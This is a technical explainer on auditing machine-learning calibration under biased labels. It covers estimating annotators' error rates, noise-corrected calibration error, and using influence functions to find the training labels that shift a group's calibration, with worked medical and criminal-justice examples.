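The estimated miss rate is 24/80 = 0.30. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/80) = 0.051, so the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because only 20 of the patients are healthy. The experts found no false alarms, but if the rate were 14%, about 5% of samples this size would still contain none.

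A sample of 100 from group A would contain about four misses among 80 sick patients. The difference between the groups' miss rates is then 0.25, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.36. Relabelling 100 people per group can therefore show that the labels are biased, but it measures the bias only roughly.

The sample has to be random within each group. If experts instead relabelled 50 recorded positives and 50 recorded negatives from group B, they would find about 27 misses among 77 sick patients, a miss rate of 35%. The auditor can correct the bias from this equal split by weighting the recorded positives and negatives by their shares of the group.

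The experts also have to be right. Hanada and Futami cite studies in which medical experts disagreed about the same cases. If the experts overlook the same unusual symptoms as the original doctors, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

For a group's overall signed error, the auditor can skip the error rates. In the sample, all of the recorded positives and 24 of the 44 recorded negatives were ill. If a large held-out set shows that 56% of the group have a positive recorded label, the true share is

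0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × (24/44) = 0.80,

with a standard error of 0.033. A calibration curve is harder, because 44 recorded negatives spread over ten bins are too few to show what share of them are ill in each bin. Error rates help here, since the same two rates apply in every bin if errors depend only on the true class.

### Several annotators per example

Expert relabelling is expensive, and for some questions no one can establish the truth. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model estimates annotators' error rates from how often they agree. Each example needs labels from at least three annotators. The model assumes that each annotator has fixed error rates for each true class, and that among examples with the same true label, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

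Suppose three doctors examine each of B's patients independently, and each misses 30% of the sick ones. Each doctor diagnoses 56% of patients. If the diagnoses were unrelated, any two doctors would both diagnose 0.56² = 31% of patients. They actually both diagnose 0.8 × 0.7² = 39%. The difference, 0.078, is the covariance of their labels. For doctors j and k it equals

Cⱼₖ = μ(1 − μ)dⱼdₖ,

where μ is the share of patients who are ill and d is 1 − a − m for each doctor. Hanada and Futami combine the three covariances with T, the average product of the three doctors' deviations from their own means. The d terms cancel, which leaves

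T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = 1/(μ(1 − μ)) − 4.

In the example the left side is 2.25, so μ is either 0.80 or 0.20. Both fit, because swapping the meanings of "ill" and "healthy" leaves the data unchanged. If the auditor assumes one of the doctors is more likely to diagnose a sick patient than a healthy one, μ is 0.80. The covariances then give d = 0.7, which together with the doctors' average of 0.56 gives a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 0.30.

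Software usually fits the model by expectation–maximisation. The method starts with a guess at the error rates, then repeats two steps: it calculates each example's probability of being positive, and it updates the error rates from those probabilities. It can settle on a poor solution, so running it from several starting points is worthwhile.

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites an earlier result that at least three informative labels per example are needed. Hanada and Futami show why two are too few. In the case they describe, two annotators each label half the examples positive and agree on 62% of them. Each annotator might be wrong about 26% of the time, or one might be almost always right and the other wrong 38% of the time.

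Shared mistakes are the main danger. If the three doctors read the same notes and overlook the same patients, they agree on every patient. The model then estimates that the doctors made no errors and that only 56% of the group are ill. An auditor should also fit the model separately in each group, because a pooled fit gives all groups the same error rates.

A majority vote is simpler but leaves some of the bias. If three independent doctors each miss 30% of sick patients, the majority vote still misses 22%. The recorded share of positives rises from 56% to 63%, so a score of 0.74 still looks too high.

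### Two annotators and two populations

If only two annotators labelled each example, the Hui–Walter design, a 1980 method from research on diagnostic tests, can use a second population in place of a third annotator. The six unknowns are each annotator's two error rates and the share of examples in each population that are truly positive. Each population provides three equations, one each for the share of examples that the first annotator, the second annotator, and both labelled positive. The resulting six equations determine the unknowns if the two populations have different shares of truly positive examples.

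The design assumes that each annotator has the same error rates in both populations. Demographic groups are a bad choice because label bias would violate this assumption. Hanada and Futami instead divide people into high scorers and low scorers, and an auditor can do the same within each demographic group. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the share of true positives must differ between the two populations. If it differs only slightly, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimated rates.

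Annotators must also miss the same proportion of positives among low scorers as among high scorers. This assumption fails if mild cases get lower scores and are easier to miss. You can't detect the problem from the data, because solving for the six unknowns uses all six equations.

### Noise-corrected ECE

Once the error rates are known, an auditor can correct the calibration measure. Hanada and Futami replace each recorded label A, which is 1 or 0, with a corrected label:

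corrected label = (A − a) / (b − a),

where a is the false-alarm rate and b = 1 − m is the chance that a true positive has a positive recorded label. For group B, a is 0 and b is 0.7, so a recorded positive becomes 1/0.7 = 1.43 and a recorded negative stays at 0. These values are not guesses about individual patients. Their average, 0.56 × 1.43 = 0.80, is the true share of positives. Limiting each value to the range from 0 to 1 would bring back the uncorrected 0.56.

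The noise-corrected ECE uses the ordinary formula but replaces the share of positives in each bin with the average corrected label. In the example, it gives both groups an error of 0.06, and the false gap disappears. The correction assumes that, within each true class, the chance of a label error doesn't depend on a person's score. If there are several annotators, the auditor corrects each annotator's labels using that annotator's error rates, then averages the corrected labels.

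The difference between this estimate and the true ECE has three sources. Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions, as in any binned ECE. Sampling error comes from the limited number of held-out examples, and dividing by b − a enlarges it. The last source is error in the estimated rates. For a single annotator it is at most

max(|â − a|, |b̂ − b|) / (b̂ − â),

where â and b̂ are the estimates. If relabelling put B's miss rate at 40% instead of 30%, the corrected share of positives would be 0.56/0.6 = 0.93 instead of 0.80. Hanada and Futami point out that their bound contains the unknown true rates, so an auditor can't use it as a confidence interval.

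For problems with many classes, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the accuracy in each bin using only that bin's average rate of label errors. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) estimates calibration errors in subgroups from a sample of confirmed positives, a sample of unlabelled people and the overall share of positives.

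That approach requires the confirmed positives to be a random sample of all positives, which label bias prevents. In the example, B's patients make up 10% of the sick but only 7.6% of the diagnosed (56 of 740). If we used the diagnosed patients as the confirmed positives, we would estimate that 61% of B's patients are ill, so the score of 0.74 would still look too high.

### Tests of the corrected measure

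Hanada and Futami first tested their measure on artificial data with known probabilities. Three simulated annotators had false-alarm rates of 8%, 13% and 18% and miss rates of 16%, 11% and 6%. When the same 8,000 examples were used to estimate these rates and to calculate the ECE, the average error was 0.013 for a perfectly calibrated model and about 0.004 for two miscalibrated models with true ECEs of 0.090 and 0.083. The larger error for the calibrated model reflects ECE's upward bias in finite samples. Using half the examples for each step made the results worse for all three models.

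A majority vote did nearly as well as the correction for one of the miscalibrated models. This is unsurprising, because the annotators are accurate enough that the majority is wrong about only 3% of positives and 4% of negatives. For the other miscalibrated model, the correction had a clearer advantage in larger samples.

The next experiment used four real tabular datasets with simulated annotators and treated the original labels as the truth. The table shows the average distance between the corrected ECE and the ECE computed on the original labels, for different ways of obtaining the error rates.

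| Source of the error rates | 2 annotators | 3 annotators | 4 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates supplied | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Hui–Walter design with two score groups | 0.010 | – | – |
| Dawid–Skene model | – | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Annotators' labels combined with ten score bins | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

These simulations satisfied the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. Real annotators may violate it, so Hanada and Futami ran a stress test on CIFAR-10N, a dataset with three human labels for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They reduced the ten classes to animals and vehicles, took scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth. They then measured ECE for the raw scores and for two recalibrated versions, one fitted to the average human response and the other to the corrected labels.

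| Scores | ECE on original labels | ECE on average human response | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Fitted to the average response | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Fitted to the corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The uncorrected audit ranked the three versions in reverse order. The scores fitted to human mistakes looked almost perfect when checked against labels with the same mistakes. The corrected measure ranked the versions correctly and came within 0.004 of the reference for each one, although nobody had verified its assumptions for these labels.

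Hanada and Futami's conditions were favourable in other ways too. They had 20,000 images to estimate error rates and another 20,000 to measure ECE, and they did not compare demographic groups. They applied one set of error rates to all the images, which would not work where there is label bias.

### Correcting a small group

An auditor who suspects label bias has to estimate the rates and apply the correction separately in each group. In a small group this is costly. The variance of a corrected label is the variance of the recorded label divided by (b − a)². For group B, the standard error of the corrected share of positives is

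√(0.56 × 0.44 / n) / 0.7.

The table compares this with the standard error from correct labels. The last column also includes the uncertainty from estimating the miss rate on a separate sample of 100 relabelled patients, when the false-alarm rate is known to be zero.

| Held-out patients in group B | Correct labels | Corrected labels, miss rate known | Corrected labels, miss rate estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
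| 100 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.059 |

Even when the miss rate is known, 100 recorded labels from this group provide only about as much information as 32 correct ones. When the miss rate is estimated, the standard error never falls much below 0.06, however many held-out patients there are, and only more relabelling would reduce it further.

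With 100 held-out patients and an estimated miss rate, the corrected signed error is −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.12, so the auditor can't tell whether the scores are too high or too low. This is still better than the uncorrected interval of 0.08 to 0.28, which lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. But measuring the signed error directly with the 100 expert labels would have given a standard error of 0.04. In a small group, this is often a better use of expert labels than estimating error rates.

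The correction also increases ECE's small-sample bias. Suppose a group of 100 is perfectly calibrated with evenly spread scores, but 30% of its positives are labelled negative and none of its negatives are labelled positive. With ten bins, its average ECE is about 0.10 using the true labels and 0.15 using the corrected labels. The corrected signed error doesn't have this bias if the label error rates are known.

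### When the error rates remain unknown

If no one can estimate the error rates, an auditor can calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. In group B, if there are no false alarms and the miss rate is m, a score of 0.74 is too low when 0.56/(1 − m) is above 0.74, which requires m to be above about 24%. The auditor can then ask whether doctors are likely to miss about a quarter of the sick patients in this group.

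Fogliato and colleagues developed this approach for criminal risk scores. In the COMPAS data, a standard test showed no significant difference in calibration between Black and White defendants when the outcome was rearrest. They supposed that some White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, while the records for Black defendants were complete. Twenty hidden reoffenders, all at score level 8 out of 10, would make the difference significant. If at most about 10% of the reoffenders at any score level could be hidden, 30 would be enough.

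Undetected reoffending could also create an apparent calibration gap. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest relative to Black offenders'. If 1,001 White offenders (6.9% of all White reoffenders) had reoffended without being caught, the score could be equally well calibrated for reoffending in both groups.

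Both calculations are extreme cases, because they place the hidden reoffenders at the score levels where they would change the result most.

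## Calculating which training labels move a group's calibration

Suppose an audit finds that a model's scores for one group are too low, and the auditor suspects wrong training labels. To find the labels responsible, the auditor could change one label, retrain the model, measure the group's calibration, and repeat for every example. With 100,000 training examples, that means training 100,000 models. Influence functions estimate how each label change would affect the group's calibration, using a single trained model.

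The estimate is possible because calibration error is calculated from the labels in a series of steps. Changing a label changes the average loss, which changes the parameters (the model's internal numbers) that minimise it. The new parameters produce new scores, which produce a new calibration error. If every step is smooth, the chain rule of calculus gives the label's effect on calibration error as the product of the steps' rates of change.

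### How far one example moves the parameters

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply them to modern machine learning. The paper's derivation uses the gradient and Hessian of the loss.

The gradient, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Once training has minimised the average loss, every entry in its gradient is zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the average further.

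The Hessian, H, is a table showing how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter changes, so it measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If something tilts the loss, the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the tilt into how far the parameters move to reach the new minimum. With one parameter, H⁻¹ is 1/H, so the parameter moves further when the curve is flatter. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) makes the same point for models with many parameters.

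Now give one of the n training examples a little extra weight, ε. Training minimises the average loss plus ε times that example's loss, L. If the parameters move by Δ, the slopes of the average loss change from zero to about HΔ, and the extra term adds about ε∇L. At the new minimum the total slope is zero again:

HΔ + ε∇L ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L.

The minus sign means that extra weight moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the example's own loss. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one sets ε to −1/n and moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L / n.

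For any smooth quantity M measured on the held-out set, the chain rule multiplies this movement by the gradient of M:

influence of extra weight on M = −∇M · H⁻¹∇L.

Koh and Liang used the loss on one test example as M. Adebayo and colleagues used a group metric, such as calibration error, instead. An intermediate line of their derivation has an extra minus sign, but their final formula matches the one above.

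A positive value means that giving the example more weight raises the calibration error, so the example is harmful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same sign convention for loss. Other work, such as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, measures the effect of removing an example, which reverses the sign. Anyone using influence software needs to know which convention it follows.

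### Changing the label

Removing an example discards its inputs as well as its label, but an auditor who suspects a wrong label wants to know what would happen if the label were different. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) treats relabelling as removing the example with its old label and adding it back with the new one. Combining the two movements gives

Δ ≈ −H⁻¹(∇L with new label − ∇L with old label) / n.

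This becomes very simple for logistic regression, where the score s depends on a weighted sum of the inputs x and the weights are the parameters. With log loss, the gradient for an example with recorded label y is (s − y)x. Altering the label by d changes that gradient by −d·x, so

Δ ≈ H⁻¹x · d / n.

Here d is +1 when a label changes from negative to positive and −1 for the reverse. Multiplying by ∇M gives the label's influence on M.

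Adebayo and colleagues' version of this formula gives the effect per unit increase in the label. We multiply it by d/n to get the effect of a flip. Without the factor d, a recorded positive and a recorded negative with the same inputs get the same value, even though flipping them has opposite effects.

In logistic regression, removing an example moves the parameters in the same direction as flipping its label, but by a smaller amount. The effect of removal equals the effect of a flip multiplied by the distance between the score and the recorded label. For a recorded negative, removal has 90% of the effect of a flip if the score is 0.9, and 10% if the score is 0.1. Unlike the label version, the reweighting version therefore gives more importance to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

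### The gradient of ECE

Adebayo and colleagues wrote their formulas for a general metric, so applying them to ECE requires its gradient. Assume that no score crosses a bin edge. The share of positives in each bin then stays the same, because it depends only on the held-out labels, and only the mean score sₖ changes. For a group with N held-out members, nₖ of them in bin k,

∇ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × cₖ × ∇sₖ,

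where cₖ is +1 if the bin's scores are too high and −1 if they are too low. For logistic regression, ∇sₖ is the average of s(1 − s)x over the people in the bin.

Adebayo and colleagues used the version of ECE based on accuracy. In that version, cₖ shows whether confidence is too high or too low, and a score s below 0.5 contributes with the opposite sign because its confidence is 1 − s.

The held-out labels affect the gradient only through the signs cₖ, so errors in those labels change it only if they make a bin's scores look too high when they are too low, or the reverse. That can easily happen. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients who all score 0.74, group B's score looks 0.18 too high on the recorded labels but is really 0.06 too low. An auditor using those labels would get the wrong sign for every influence on B's ECE and conclude that correcting missed diagnoses makes calibration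 worse.

Chance can also reverse the sign of a bin's error when the group is small. Suppose a bin has ten held-out people, a mean score of 0.55 and a true share of positives of 0.5. The scores are too high, but in 38% of samples at least six of the ten people are positive, which makes the scores look too low. The signed error is a safer first choice than ECE because it has only one sign, estimated from the whole group, and its gradient is the average of ∇s over the group.

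The gradient of ECE doesn't exist everywhere. If a bin's mean score equals its share of positives, moving the mean score in either direction raises the error, and the slope changes from −1 to +1. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) points out this problem for absolute calibration error in general. ECE can also jump when a score crosses a bin edge if scores are too high in one of the two bins and too low in the other, because the move changes which errors cancel. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) notes that the accuracy version has another break where the predicted class changes.

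One remedy is to let each score belong partly to several bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a method that calculates each bin's share from the score's distance to the bin's centre and a temperature, which controls how gradually the shares change. With centres 0.1 apart and a temperature of 0.001, a score of 0.69 counts 88% towards the bin centred on 0.65 and 12% towards the one centred on 0.75. This removes the jumps at the bin edges, but the absolute value still causes a break at zero error, which squaring the errors removes.

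Koh and Liang had a similar problem with a training loss that has a sharp corner. Influence estimates based on the original loss were far too large. Estimates based on a smoothed version had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects of actually removing examples and retraining on the original loss.

### A group with one parameter

A logistic regression model with one parameter per group and no other inputs gives everyone in a group the same score. In this new example, the training data contain 1,000 patients, 100 of them in group B. Of B's patients, 80 are ill, but doctors missed ten of them, so only 70 are labelled positive. The model gives B's patients a score of 0.70. In a held-out set with correct labels, 80% of B's patients are positive, so B's ECE is 0.10.

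B's entry in the Hessian is the average of s(1 − s) over all 1,000 examples, counting only B's patients: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.021. Relabelling one recorded negative as positive therefore moves B's parameter by

(1 / 0.021) × 1 / 1,000 = 0.048.

The score changes by s(1 − s) = 0.21 per unit of the parameter, so it rises by 0.21 × 0.048 = 0.01. Retraining gives the same result, since 71 positives out of 100 produce a score of 0.71. B's scores are too low, so the rise lowers its ECE by 0.01.

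| Change to one of B's examples | Estimated change in score | Change after retraining | Estimated change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a recorded negative | +0.0100 | +0.0100 | −0.0100 |
| Relabel a recorded positive | −0.0100 | −0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| Remove a recorded negative | +0.0070 | +0.0071 | −0.0070 |
| Remove a recorded positive | −0.0030 | −0.0030 | +0.0030 |

If B had 10,000 training examples, relabelling one of them would move its score by only 0.0001. A single label matters more in a small group because fewer other labels help determine the parameter.

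We can estimate the effect of changing several labels by adding their influences. Correcting the ten wrong labels gives a sum of −0.10, which matches the actual fall in ECE to zero. But relabelling all 30 recorded negatives gives −0.30, which would make the ECE −0.20, an impossible value. The score would instead rise to 1, and the ECE would be 0.20. The sum fails because the ECE's gradient changes sign once the score passes 0.80.

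Adding up the estimated influences of individual examples can also give the wrong total because examples interact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) presents a method meant to include these interactions. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) estimated the effects of removing large sets of examples from real datasets. Their estimates correlated well with the actual effects but were often far off in size. The researchers also showed that even this correlation isn't guaranteed.

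### Labels that matter and labels that are wrong

In the example, all 30 recorded negatives have the same label influence, although only ten of them are wrong. Influence shows which labels affect B's calibration and, in this case, the direction in which corrections should go, but not which of the 30 patients are ill.

Other inputs can help with that. Suppose 60 of B's patients have an abnormal heart trace and 40 have a normal one, and the model has a separate parameter for each kind of patient.

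| | Abnormal trace | Normal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 |
| Recorded positives | 49 | 21 |
| Score | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Recorded negatives | 11 | 19 |
| Wrong recorded negatives | 7 | 3 |
| Change in B's average score from relabelling one | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Change in B's average score from removing one | 0.0082 | 0.0053 |

Label influence on the average score is the same for all 30 recorded negatives, even though those with an abnormal trace are four times as likely to be wrong (64% against 16%). This is because a logistic regression trained without regularisation makes a group's average score equal to its recorded share of positives, provided the model has a parameter that applies to everyone in that group and to nobody else. Flipping any label in a group of 100 therefore moves the average by 0.01. The removal figures differ because they include the distance between score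 and label. An auditor can use label influence to choose the group and the direction of correction, then review the labels that disagree most with the score.

Correct labels can have high influence. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their data on about 20,000 patients included 24 children, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Nobody had altered their labels. The model was wrong because those four children were unrepresentative, and relabelling them would have introduced errors into the data.

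### Influence on calibration and influence on loss

Most software calculates influence on held-out loss. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026), for example, averages each training example's influence on loss over all the test examples that the model misclassified. Loss depends both on calibration and on how well the scores separate positives from negatives, so the labels that most affect loss may not be the ones that most affect calibration.

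For logistic regression, a held-out person contributes (s − y)x to the gradient of the loss and c·s(1 − s)x to the gradient of ECE. The person's own outcome y appears directly in the loss term, but it affects the ECE term only through c, which depends on whether the bin's predictions are too high or too low on average.

A label change can improve a group's ECE but increase its loss. Suppose a group has 50 younger patients with a score of 0.62 and 50 older patients with a score of 0.66, and both scores fall in the same bin. In truth, 50% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones are ill. The bin's mean score is 0.64 and its true share of positives is 0.65, so the mean score is 0.01 too low. If the model has a parameter for each age group, relabelling one younger patient as positive raises the younger patients' score to 0.64 and cuts the ECE from 0.01 to zero. It also moves their score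 further from the true rate of 0.50, which increases the loss. An auditor should be suspicious of such a correction and repeat the calculation with narrower bins.

Influence on overall loss has a different weakness because large groups dominate it. A label that worsens the scores for a group with 5% of the held-out examples can appear helpful because it slightly improves everyone else's scores. Calculating the loss for each group separately avoids this.

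### How labels in one group affect another

Labels in group A can change group B's calibration whenever the two groups share parameters. In the example where all 1,000 patients score 0.74, the model has a single parameter, and relabelling any patient moves everyone's score by 0.001. Doctors missed 36 sick patients in A and 24 in B. Correcting A's labels would raise B's score by 0.036, and correcting B's own labels would raise it by 0.024. So 60% of B's calibration error comes from wrong labels in A, even though A has a much lower miss rate.

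If B has a parameter of its own, A's labels have little effect on B's average score but can tilt its calibration curve. Suppose both groups share the parameter for blood pressure, and doctors miss the disease mostly in A's patients with high blood pressure. The model then learns too weak a link between blood pressure and disease, so B's patients with high blood pressure score too low and its other patients score too high. B's signed error stays close to zero, while its ECE rises.

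A training example can help one group and harm another. *IFFair*, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), adds up each training example's influence on the loss within each group. One version gives less weight to examples whose removal would reduce the loss in the disadvantaged group and increase it in the other. The method is designed to equalise decisions and error rates, but the same approach works for calibration. A label's influence on the difference between two groups' ECE values is its influence on one group's ECE minus its influence on the other's.

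### What retraining would show instead

Leave-one-out retraining, which means retraining the model without one example, measures the actual effect of removing that example rather than a straight-line estimate of it. For logistic regression, the estimate is often close to the actual effect. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and compared the two for the 500 training images with the most influence on one misclassified test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

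The estimates become less reliable when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic regression on image, text and audio data and found that influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing examples. The standard formula ignores that removing an example also removes its share of the loss's curvature. For logistic regression, dividing the estimate by 1 − h corrects most of the underestimate, where h, the example's leverage, is that share.

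In a model with one parameter per group, leverage is one divided by the group's size, so the underestimate is worst in small groups. If a group has ten examples, seven of them positive, removing a negative raises the score from 0.700 to 7/9, or 0.778. The standard estimate of this increase is 0.070 instead of 0.078, and dividing by 0.9 corrects it. For a group of 100, the shortfall is only 1%. Relabelling doesn't need this correction in logistic regression, because the example stays in the data and its curvature doesn't depend on its label.

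Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of removing an example, whereas the auditor wants to know the effect of correcting its label. Removing B's ten mislabelled patients would leave 70 positives among 90 patients, a score of 0.78, while correcting their labels gives 0.80.

Even retraining is an unreliable reference for neural networks, because training involves random choices. Suppose the difference in a group's calibration error between paired training runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. Detecting an effect of 0.01 from one label would take about 31 pairs of runs, and an effect of 0.0001 would take more than 300,000.

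Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as a random draw from many possible models and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of those models. In a small simulated task, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate an example's effect over a long training run even when the loss has many minima. This gives some theoretical support for using influence functions on neural networks, where their original derivation doesn't hold.

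*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence estimates match leave-one-out retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects for a small neural network, but they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

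### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with p³. This is manageable for logistic regression, and Adebayo and colleagues ran their influence calculations only on models of that kind. For the online comments, they reduced the inputs from 768 numbers per comment to 50, so the Hessian has about 2,500 entries. The neural network ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries.

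The calculation requires only v = H⁻¹∇M, a list with one number per parameter, which can be found without computing the whole inverse. For a given group, the same v works for every training label. In logistic regression, altering label j by d changes M by v · xⱼ × d/n. An auditor studying five groups solves for v five times, once per group, then scores each label with a quick multiplication.

Iterative methods start with a guess for v and correct it repeatedly. Software can multiply the Hessian by any list of numbers without building the table, using about as much computation as calculating a gradient. Conjugate gradients, a standard method, uses these products over the whole training set to adjust v until Hv equals ∇M. LiSSA bases each correction on a few random examples, which takes less computation but gives noisier results. Koh and Liang got accurate results by averaging ten LiSSA runs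 of 5,000 steps each. Zhu and Cangelosi warn that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps.

The formula can give meaningless results for neural networks, because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small number λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01.

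Damping can make labels from small groups look less influential than they are. In the one-parameter example, B's curvature is 0.021, and damping of 0.01 cuts the estimated effect of a flip by about a third, from 0.010 to 0.007. If group A's 900 patients also score 0.70, A's curvature is 0.189, and the same damping cuts its estimates by only 5%. An auditor comparing groups should repeat the calculation with several values of λ and check that the ranking of labels stays the same.

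Other methods replace the Hessian with something easier to invert:

- The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network itself and keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. It never curves downwards, and for logistic regression it equals the Hessian.
- K-FAC starts from this matrix, treats each layer of the network separately, and assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it replaces a table of 69 billion entries with two tables of 262,144 each.
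- EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly. Researchers have used it on language models with 52 billion parameters.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared these approximations on small networks trained to recognise digits. Approximations closer to the real Hessian gave better influence estimates. Most of the error came from K-FAC's curvature estimates, which EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from that correction in much larger language models, so its value may depend on the model.

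Jørgensen and colleagues used simpler approximations. For a small network, they kept only the Hessian's diagonal, which leaves out interactions between parameters. For ResNet-18, they calculated the full Hessian, but only for the last layer. The last layer of a classifier is essentially logistic regression on features that the earlier layers produce, so the formulas above apply to it directly. But the estimate leaves out any effect that a wrong label had on those features.

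Dropping the Hessian and comparing gradients directly, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, takes the least compute, but it is a poor choice for comparing groups of different sizes. In the one-parameter example, relabelling a patient moves the score by 0.01 in B and by 0.001 in A. Without the Hessian, the estimate is 0.0002 for both, because the curvature is the only part of the formula that reflects how many other labels help determine a group's score.

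## How reliably the calculation finds wrong labels

An influence score estimates how much a label changes a group's calibration, but a correct label can also have high influence. Researchers have to know which labels are wrong to test whether an influence ranking finds them, so they usually plant errors in a dataset they treat as correct.

### Random flips in census, bank and comment data

Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random and trained a model on the altered data. They then ranked the training examples in several ways. The table shows the share of the top 50 examples in each ranking that had flipped labels.

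| Ranking method | Census data | Bank data | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label influence | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Reweighting influence | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| IF-Norm, another influence score | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

If 20% of all labels are wrong, 50 examples picked at random will include about ten wrong ones, and the share will usually lie between 0.09 and 0.31. Training loss and IF-Norm therefore did little or no better than chance, as did the other methods in the paper's appendix, which covers the census and bank data. The share of wrong labels was 0.15 to 0.25 for confident learning, which compares recorded labels with scores from a model that did not train on them. It was 0.16 to 0.22 for the noise-aware method MEIDTM and 0.085 to 0.31 for three measures of the model's uncertainty.

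These baselines should have done much better. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and some people have a 0.95 chance of a positive true label. A well-fitted model gives them a score of 0.77. On average, 23 of every 100 such people have a negative recorded label, and 19 of those 23 labels (83%) are flips. Recorded negatives like these have some of the highest losses in the dataset, so a ranking by loss should start with mostly flipped labels.

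Adebayo and colleagues suggest that loss fails because modern models memorise wrong labels. That explanation hardly applies here, because they ran this test on logistic regression with at most 50 inputs, which is too simple to memorise so many labels. The highest losses more likely belonged to people with unusual inputs, whose labels were correct but whose scores were extreme and wrong.

The high figures for label influence are also hard to explain. In logistic regression, the published formula depends only on an example's inputs, because it leaves out the direction of the label change. Random flips don't depend on the inputs, so ranking examples by that formula should find flipped labels no more often than chance.

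Perhaps the code did include the direction. Uniform flips pull scores towards the middle, so ECE falls when a recorded negative with a high score becomes positive, or a recorded positive with a low score becomes negative. Labels that contradict a confident score are also the most likely to be wrong, which would explain the results. But then label influence would have found errors mainly through disagreement between label and score, which loss also measures.

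Label bias makes that disagreement harder to use. In the earlier group of 100 patients, all 30 recorded negatives had the same influence on the average score, although only ten of them were wrong. Tests that flip labels uniformly don't cover this situation.

The test also covers only the top 50 examples in the ranking. The income dataset has about 110,000 training examples, so flipping 20% of the labels creates about 22,000 errors. The test therefore measures how accurate the start of the ranking is, but not how many of the remaining errors an auditor would find by reading further.

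### One-way errors in digits and chest X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues planted errors in only one direction, which is closer to label bias. They took the fours and nines from the MNIST handwritten digits, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small neural network. Their influence score averages over misclassified test images. At one threshold, it flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels (about 1,070 of 1,190) and 0.40% of the others (42 of 10,600), so about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong.

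The conditions were favourable. Jørgensen and colleagues had tried several network designs and chosen the one that the flipped labels harmed most clearly. They also knew which labels they had flipped, so they could see which thresholds worked. An auditor dealing with real errors can't check thresholds this way.

The method did much worse on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The researchers relabelled 20% of the images showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as negative and trained a larger network, ResNet-18. Flipped labels still tended to have higher influence scores, but many correct labels scored just as high. For one misclassified image, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. This is weak evidence that the method finds flipped labels, because if the two classes were equally common, about 10% of all labels were flipped, and ten images picked at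 random would include at least three flipped labels about 7% of the time. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artefacts, so they were unusual but not necessarily mislabelled.

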